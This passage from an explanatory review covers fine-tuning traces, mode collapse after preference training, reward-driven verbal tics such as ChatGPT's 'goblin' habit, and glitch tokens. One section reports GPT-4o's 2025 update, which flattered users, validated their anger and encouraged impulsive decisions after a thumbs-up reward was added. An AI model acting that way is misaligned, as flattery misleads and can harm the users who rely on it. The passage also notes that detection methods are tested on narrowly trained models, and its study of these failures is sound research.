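where h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text. This resets the activation in the direction of the bias and leaves the rest alone. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the bias had been helping there. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, which means that the bias had been making their general predictions worse. For Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, but resetting other directions had a similar effect in that model, so the test could not isolate the bias.

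Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The finding is therefore mainly a warning to safety researchers, who often train a narrow model to show unwanted behaviour and then use it to test detection methods. A method may succeed on such a model only because the training left an unusually strong trace.

Mixing in other data weakens the traces that fine-tuning leaves. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. One web text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the documents' broad subject. InstructGPT's developers had done something similar in preference training by mixing in updates on pre-training text, which greatly reduced the drop in the model's scores on standard language tests without making people like its answers less. Adding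 web text to the false documents, however, made some models learn the false facts less well, including Llama 3.2 1B, in which the smallest amount of web text removed the traces almost completely.

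## Why answers became more alike after preference training, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, users of OpenAI's newly tuned models noticed that repeating a question often produced nearly the same answer. That year, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, an older base model. When asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave widely varying replies, while the tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, even at a sampling temperature of 1. The tuned model gave many tokens in this reply a probability above 99%.

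This loss of variety became known as mode collapse, because the output shrinks towards the mode, the single most probable answer. It was also hard to steer the model away from the collapsed answers. When janus replaced the middle of the reply with an odd sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model continued from the new sentence, but its closing statement, that it is up to the individual to decide, was word for word the same as before.

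At first, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, in which a reward model scores the answers. According to a later correction to the post, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated answers, and that it showed more mode collapse than models trained with RLHF. Although the early reports were good evidence that answers were alike, they were therefore poor evidence of the cause.

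### The first controlled comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then trained a copy further with RLHF to separate the effects of the two stages. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The models hardly differed on a third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries. The RLHF model's output was also slightly less varied across single summaries of 500 different posts, which suggests that it had also drifted towards one style for every post.

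The experiment was narrower than the paper's title suggests. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the RLHF models and the fine-tuned ones, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. The loss of variety also came with higher ratings from GPT-4, which, acting as a judge, preferred the RLHF models on both summaries and instructions.

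### What the training objective rewards

RLHF normally balances a high reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for a whole answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The two sums combine into

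−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to the expression in square brackets. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible result is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

We can treat the four words that could complete "The soup was" as whole answers. If all four earn the same reward, the optimum is the starting distribution, and no variety is lost. But with a β of 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a reward 0.1 higher for "hot" multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, and raises its probability from 0.532 to 0.894. A small difference in reward can remove most of the variety, whether or not it reflects a real difference in quality.

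Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters create such differences by favouring familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. If the starting model's probability stands for familiarity, the reward becomes

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

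π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y)/β )

When α equals β, the power is 2. If the four words are equally good, their probabilities change exactly as they would at a temperature of 0.5, and the probability of "hot" rises from 0.532 to 0.704. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many equally good answers.

For longer answers, the effect differs from that of a low temperature, because the power applies to the whole text instead of each token. Suppose "hot" has ten equally likely continuations, each giving an answer with probability 0.053, and "cold" has only one, giving an answer with probability 0.323. Squaring these probabilities makes the "cold" answer more than three times as likely as all the "hot" answers together, although "hot" was the more likely first word. Lowering the temperature could not make "cold" the more likely first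 word.

The optimum only partly predicts what training does. When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the variety of summaries for each post fell, even though a larger β should have preserved variety by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

### How strong is the taste for the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used base models to measure how probable each answer was per token. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. In four other preference datasets, the more probable answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though the preferences in one of them came from GPT-4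 rather than people.

This is good evidence that more familiar answers tend to get higher ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias toward familiarity. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may be more probable for good reasons.

The estimates are also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.05 into the formula gives a power of 12.4, an extreme collapse. But for an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the matching α is 0.0057 and the power is only 1.11. Both figures are rough because the β comes from a different experiment, but the gap between them shows that the strength of mode collapse can't be calculated from these ratings.

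A bias in preference ratings also can't explain the variety lost before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, on a scale with a maximum of 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came from fine-tuning.

### The data matter as much as the method

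Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through several versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a copy after every training stage. The Think version learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. Both went through preference training and then a stage with automatically checked rewards. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

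| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Checked rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training removed far more variety from Instruct's answers than from Think's, which already had little. A third version, trained on rewards alone without the first two stages, kept 93% of its variety. So reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety much, but imitating two teachers can.

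The Instruct model's second round of fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost. The broader data are a plausible reason, though retraining a collapsed model may itself have an effect.

On a story-writing task, the Think model's stories became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. Its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting different words would therefore have missed the loss of variety in meaning.

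### Asking for several answers at once

A collapsed model can still produce varied answers when prompted for them. In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the model is prompted for several answers, typically five, each with a probability. A user or program can then pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical reply depends on the request. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different ones. They proved that if a model accurately states the probability of each answer, those probabilities could in principle recover the whole distribution of the model before preference training. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states were close to how often the states appear in a large collection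 of training text.

When asked directly for a story that opens "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three versions in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, its stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a disc jockey's collapse. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

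| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in variety came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities made a larger difference than asking for a list. In the Tulu test, Verbalized Sampling kept variety at about 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for direct requests.

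Later results were less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers, using questions with many short correct answers. After up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the simple prompt and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. Asking for probabilities therefore seems to add nothing when listing facts, but these results don't show whether it helps with creative work.

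Verbalized Sampling also takes more compute, since the model has to write several answers even if the user wants only one. The basic version made the writing somewhat worse, especially in smaller models. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether switching to another chatbot gets a different answer. They used 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

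The researchers compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

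Part of that gap arises because the answers respond to the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. It paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Convergence remains after this correction, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

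Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues had described the metaphors for time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the reanalysis, 90.2% of the answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, while many other images had small shares. Among 750 answers from 15 other, mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river. The answers were heavily concentrated on one idea, even though the two-cluster description was wrong. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

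Neither study compared the models with people. The river has been a common image for time since Heraclitus, so people might choose it almost as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Artificial Hivemind* offers evidence for one possible cause of sameness. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each answer or pair of answers. Reward models' scores matched these judgements less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, preference training with a small β can turn that difference into a strong preference. Developers who use similar reward models or train on each other's output could then produce similar chatbots, but Jiang and colleagues did not test what caused the overlap.

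### What a higher temperature can do

Raising the temperature helps to reverse the effect of preference training in simple cases, such as GPT-4o's preference for the digit 7, but it works less well for longer answers. When janus raised text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they quickly became incoherent. If preference training had only squared the probabilities of single tokens, a temperature of 2 would reverse its effect exactly.

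There may be no good setting in between. For example, suppose a collapsed model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99, while ten sensible alternatives share 0.009 and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.001.

| Total probability of | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 0.990 | 0.793 | 0.088 |
| Ten sensible alternatives | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 nonsensical tokens | 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.885 |

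At a temperature of 1.4, the sensible alternatives become more probable, but the total probability of nonsense rises far more because there are so many nonsense tokens. Truncation can remove the nonsense, but it may also remove the alternatives. At a temperature of 2, each sensible alternative is only 3% as probable as the most probable token, so min-p with its usual threshold of 10% leaves only the most probable token.

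Jiang and colleagues used these settings and found that min-p reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. An earlier version of their paper concluded that developers needed to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling rule is little evidence about other remedies, especially when the evidence that this rule increases variety is so weak. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* presents decoding and training as complementary.

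Changing the prompt has increased variety more reliably than raising the temperature. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and Verbalized Sampling prompts consistently gave a better balance of variety and quality than direct requests. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation reduce variety, even at high temperatures.

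Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. All five increased the variety of answers, as measured from embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. The researchers did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

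### When sameness is wanted

Developers intend some of this loss of variety. If a model's evidence makes a claim 80% likely, answering "probably" every time serves users better than answering "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. Safety requires even more consistency, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time would still comply 10,000 times in a million.

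On school mathematics problems, Olmo's base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the Think model in 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems. Training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve.

To estimate how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the loss came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the model had also stopped producing many acceptable answers.

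In creative writing, a language model acting as judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but those stories were 63% less varied. The version trained on rewards alone kept nearly all the variety, but its stories won only about half the time. The Think and Instruct training therefore helps a reader who wants one story, but it may hurt someone collecting a hundred story ideas.

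Training on outputs that are too alike can also harm other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics questions with each prompting method, then fine-tuned smaller models on the questions with worked solutions. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in lists and 36.1% with questions from Verbalized Sampling.

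### Training that preserves variety

One approach changes the penalty in preference training. The usual KL divergence averages over the trained model's own answers, so an answer that the model has stopped giving hardly counts. Suppose two answers start at 50% each and training moves them to 99.99% and 0.01%. The usual penalty is 0.69, and it could never exceed ln 2, or 0.693, even if the second answer disappeared completely. The forward KL divergence averages over the starting model's answers instead:

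Σ π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) )

The penalty is 3.91 in this case and grows without limit as the second answer's probability approaches zero. Karouzos and colleagues list this penalty among several proposed remedies. Its drawback is that it helps preserve every answer the starting model would give, including bad ones.

Another approach adds variety to the reward. Suppose a model writes ten equally good metaphors for time, nine comparing it to a river and one to a glacier. An ordinary reward would score all ten the same. A reward that included variety would score the glacier higher, so training would make such answers more common. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) both use reinforcement learning to train for quality and variety together.

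The effect of rewarding variety depends on how difference is measured. Olmo's Think model would have scored well on a reward for unusual wording, even though its stories converged in content while their language became more varied. A reward based on embeddings comes closer to measuring differences in ideas, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea. Developers also have to decide where to apply the reward, because variety that improves a list of story ideas would be a fault in a dosage calculation. According to Karouzos and colleagues, current methods cannot preserve variety only where it is useful.

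## Favourite words and stray tokens, 2023 to 2026

Preference training can make whole answers more alike, and it can also make a model overuse a single word or phrase. The opposite problem occurs with tokens that received almost no training, which are in the vocabulary but have little or no learned meaning. ChatGPT showed signs of both problems in 2026, when goblins turned up in its metaphors and Chinese gambling advertisements in its chat titles.

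### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the overall level did not seem alarming at the time.

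The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time their distribution suggested a cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the hidden instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

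The instructions partly explain this, since they encourage whimsical metaphors. But mentions of goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

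This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. This hardly affects the outcome, since training that favours playful answers containing goblins makes goblins more probable whichever feature earned the reward. Preference training can also turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in frequency.

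The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. One possible explanation is that training raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount in every context, which fits the fact that the model uses the same parameters in all of them. For a rare word, adding 2.3 to the logit multiplies the probability by about 10, whether it starts at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The relative increase would therefore be about the same everywhere, while Nerdy answers would still use the word far more often.

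The habit could then return through fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples, so a highly rewarded answer containing "goblin" can end up in the next model's training data. That model can then learn the word from the examples even if no reward favours it any more. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously frequent uses of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

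OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had. Because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, this is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the instructions.

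OpenAI resorted to a written instruction that GPT-5.5 in Codex should "never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes the GitHub document that made it public.

Some critics called the fix superficial, arguing that OpenAI had removed one habit without showing that it understood how its training creates and spreads habits in general. Another complaint was that the account doesn't explain where the goblins first came from, since users had apparently noticed them in April 2025, months before GPT-5.1. The relapse seems to support the critics, but GPT-5.5 never had the full fix. A fairer test would be a model that OpenAI trained from the start without the reward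 and with the filtered data, though success would only show that the filtered words had gone.

### GPT-4o's flattery

A year before the goblin report, a different reward caused a more serious problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

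OpenAI explained in a May 2025 post that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the new reward and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

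In both cases, a reward for something reasonable also favoured something nobody wanted. The word "goblin" was much easier to trace, because a text search can count it and a filter can remove it. No single word identifies flattery, so finding it takes a dedicated test, which OpenAI's checks before release did not include.

### "Delve", "not X but Y" and "rather than"

The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so a single answer isn't enough to identify one.

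The best-known early example was "delve". Tom Juzek and Zina Ward investigated why models overused it and words such as "intricate". According to Boggia's *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), they found no evidence that the network's design, the decoding rule or the raw training text was responsible. Their comparisons of models were consistent with a role for preference training, but they left the question open. Such words also suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from this excess that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

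Complaints later shifted from single words to constructions, especially "It's not X, it's Y". Boggia measured this family of phrases in texts by three sizes of Claude and found that the models used them much more than people did only in speeches, at 33.5 per 10,000 words against 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used them far less than people did, at 1.3 against 8.2. This evidence is weak because neither difference would remain significant after a correction for testing seven genres, and the human speeches were at least a century old.

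Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" on a larger scale, in 5,285 answers from five commercial models. The models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in comparable kinds of text. They then asked whether each use served a purpose. For example, "The problem is not the processor but the disk" is useful if someone has just replaced the processor, but unnecessary if nobody has mentioned it. Of 307 uses by models, 1.3% were wrong and 52.8% were unnecessary. In human text, 33.3% were unnecessary, though that figure is based on only 33 uses.

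One model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not because he finally won, but because he had given more than twenty years for it, although nobody had suggested the first explanation. A language model acting as judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still chose it over a plainer version.

Where the construction was unnecessary, three of five reward models scored "not X, but Y" above the same content written as "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Two language models acting as judges also favoured "not X, but Y", and just as much when the context gave no reason for it. In all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues examined, the construction was more frequent in the fine-tuned version than in the base version. It was more frequent still in the preference-trained version, which two of the families had.

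Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found similar preferences behind a related phrase, "rather than". Its rate in papers on natural language processing (NLP) in 2026 was about seven times that in 2019. The researchers also had several models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones.

| Phrase | Human text | Model text |
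|---|---|---|
| "Not X but Y" in English speeches, per 10,000 words | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| "Not X but Y" in informal English answers, per 10,000 words | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Mandarin equivalent, per 10,000 characters | 0.94 | 2.4 to 8.7 |
| "Rather than" in 200 NLP papers from 2019 and GPT-6-sol's versions, per 1,000 words | 0.11 | 1.98 |

In two datasets of human preferences, the odds that raters chose an answer were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high if it contained "rather than", after correcting for length. Four open reward models also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with an equally long clause that drew no contrast.

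However, the phrase was rare after fine-tuning and no more common by the end of training in Tülu 3 8B, the one open model that Zamaraeva and colleagues followed from stage to stage. Peng and colleagues' open models also started from very low levels, and ten of the twelve versions used the Mandarin construction less than people did. So there is good evidence that raters and reward models favour these phrases, but much less evidence that this preference alone causes their heavy use in commercial models, and the data needed to settle the question are not public.

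### Turning a habit down

Telling a model to avoid a phrase can work quite well. When Boggia added one line to Italian prompts telling Claude models to avoid "not X but Y" and similar constructions, the rate of these constructions fell by 72% in speeches and 70% in argumentative essays.

Fine-tuning can push the rate well below the human level of roughly 12 to 14 per 10,000 words. When Boggia trained a small set of add-on parameters for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on plainly worded answers, the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. At three quarters strength, the add-on brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3, close to the human level, but at a quarter strength it raised the rate in promotional text from 68.5 to 96.0. An earlier attempt with preference training had slightly increased the overall rate. These were small experiments without significance tests, and Boggia checked only informally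 whether the texts kept their meaning.

A habit can also change form. When GPT-6-sol revised the papers it had written, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Zamaraeva and colleagues found few sentences in which one phrase directly replaced the other. Checking only for banned phrases such as "rather than" would have shown an improvement, even though the model was drawing at least as many contrasts as before.

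### Are readers just tired of the words?

One reply is that the words are harmless, and that readers tire of them mainly because they see them so often. OpenAI conceded that a single "little goblin" could even be charming. This would also explain why preference training misses the problem, since a rater who compares two answers sees the word once and can't mark it down for how often it appears elsewhere.

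In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 annoying, and the other 8.3%. A typical 2026 paper uses the phrase six times. If each use annoys a reader independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 52% for the first researcher and 41% for the second. The two seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, so an editor who removed everything that bothered one of them would leave most of what bothered the other.

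Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the same two readers, just as tired of the phrase, found only 1.6% and 0% of the uses from 2019 annoying. The annoying uses also tended to praise the option the author had chosen and criticise the alternative, which was often a position that nobody would defend. Both readers had co-written the paper and expected the newer uses to annoy them, but they couldn't see the dates. It remains unclear whether annoyance grows with exposure. One reader had the impression that it did, but that reader's rate of annoyance stayed flat during the labelling.

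### Tokens that training hardly touches

Rewards can promote meaningless text as well as favourite words. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained on their own checks of their stories began inserting stray non-English tokens. In one sample, a string of underscores and symbols interrupts a sentence.

Other stray text has an older cause: the way developers build a model's vocabulary. Most use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a collection of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The merges depend only on frequency, so a username or an advertisement that appears often enough becomes a token of its own. The method also keeps the intermediate pieces. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", which hardly ever appears except as part of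 the username "TheNitromeFan".

Developers often build a model's vocabulary from a different, smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. If the training text leaves out the pages a token came from, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model is rarely or never trained on it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain what happens to such a token's numbers. In many models each token has two lists of numbers, called embeddings. The network reads the input embedding when the token appears in the context. It uses the output embedding wᵢ to compute the token's logit from the hidden state h:

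zᵢ = wᵢ · h

The gradient for the output embedding follows from the gradient for the logit:

∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

For a token that never occurs, yᵢ is always 0, so every training step pushes its logit down. The output embeddings of all unused tokens therefore drift in much the same direction, and the model learns to avoid writing them. Their input embeddings get no such push, so they stay near their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the developers use weight decay. When a user's message contains one of these tokens, the network receives an embedding that training never made meaningful.

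### From SolidGoldMagikarp to gpt-oss

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 behaved bizarrely when asked to repeat certain tokens whose embeddings were close to the average of all embeddings. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. The finding made these tokens famous, and people soon called them glitch tokens.

Land and Bartolo turned the search into a routine. For models with separate input embeddings, they look for unusually small ones. For the others, they average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference u, and compute each token's distance from it:

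distance of token i = 1 − (wᵢ · u) / (|wᵢ| |u|)

A distance near zero means that the token's embedding points the same way as those of the unused tokens. The researchers take the 2% of the vocabulary with the smallest distances as candidates, then test each one with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token. They count a candidate as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. On OLMo, an open model, they confirmed 175 of 993 candidates. Testing all 49,575 tokens found only 16 more.

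Their results also show how much depends on the match between vocabulary and training text.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same data they used to train the model, and it had hardly any undertrained tokens. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary with different training data and got many more. Other factors also matter. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 models of different sizes had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common.

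OpenAI's commercial models were harder to examine until August 2025, when the company released gpt-oss, a pair of open models with largely the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5. About 936 of its tokens, most of them reserved markers, had very small embeddings, as expected of tokens never used in training. But many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites had unusually large embeddings, which suggests that the model had seen them in training.

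An outside researcher asked GPT-5 to translate 50 Chinese tokens with large embeddings, four times each. It translated some correctly every time but never got others right. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word that means "people" in Malayalam. It failed to copy the word, but its reply is too close in meaning to be random. These answers also suggest that at least some of the tokens were rare in training but not absent.

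### Gambling phrases in ChatGPT's output

In 2026, such phrases began to appear in OpenAI's output though no user had typed them. In *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 dates the first reports to late January, when developers noticed gambling advertisements in messages and code that GPT-5.3 wrote during very long Codex sessions.

By February the problem had reached developers who used the models in their own software. In the forum thread *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, one of them reported that when GPT-5.2 was supposed to call a function, it alternated between the function's name and the names of Chinese lottery sites, with some Thai mixed in. It then repeated only the function's name until the developer restarted the server. The developer's instructions contained no Chinese, and the model had not searched the web. After removing two settings, one of which limited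 the number of function calls to zero, the developer could no longer reproduce the problem.

In mid-August the phrases spread to the titles ChatGPT gives conversations, where ordinary users saw them. They became less common in September but did not disappear.

OpenAI has confirmed very little of this. 爱范儿 reports that the company's support staff first addressed the problem on July 25, when they wrote that they knew about it and expected future model updates to fix it. They did not give a cause, and everything else is conjecture by people outside the company.

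爱范儿's own theory is that a small reasoning model writes the titles, sometimes fails to stop, and then picks a token it can't interpret because it has nothing sensible left to write. One title did contain what looks like leaked reasoning, a note in English that the answer must have one to four Chinese words, and others ended in runs of symbols. To explain where the tokens come from, the article cites a 2025 study of the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, in which advertisements made up 68% of the Chinese tokens of four characters and 98% of those with six or more. If OpenAI then filtered the advertisements out of the training text, the model would have many tokens it can't interpret, most of them about gambling or pornography.

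The first part is plausible, but the second is harder to accept, because training pushes down the logits of tokens that never occur, which should make a model especially unlikely to write them. Tokens it saw a few times are better candidates. 爱范儿's own examples support this. A title about the happiness of Sisyphus ended with a phrase about an entertainment manager, and one about a comic continued with the Kannada word for "picture". If these links in meaning are real, the model had learned something about the tokens it inserted. The examples are few, though, and one writer selected them.

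The decoding rule might also contribute. After a complete title, the end marker should have nearly all the probability, and truncation would then remove every other token. If the end marker's probability is too low, many odd tokens can remain. OpenAI hasn't published the settings it uses for titles, and faults in the serving software can also produce stray characters, so nobody outside the company can yet tell these causes apart.

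### Repairing glitch tokens

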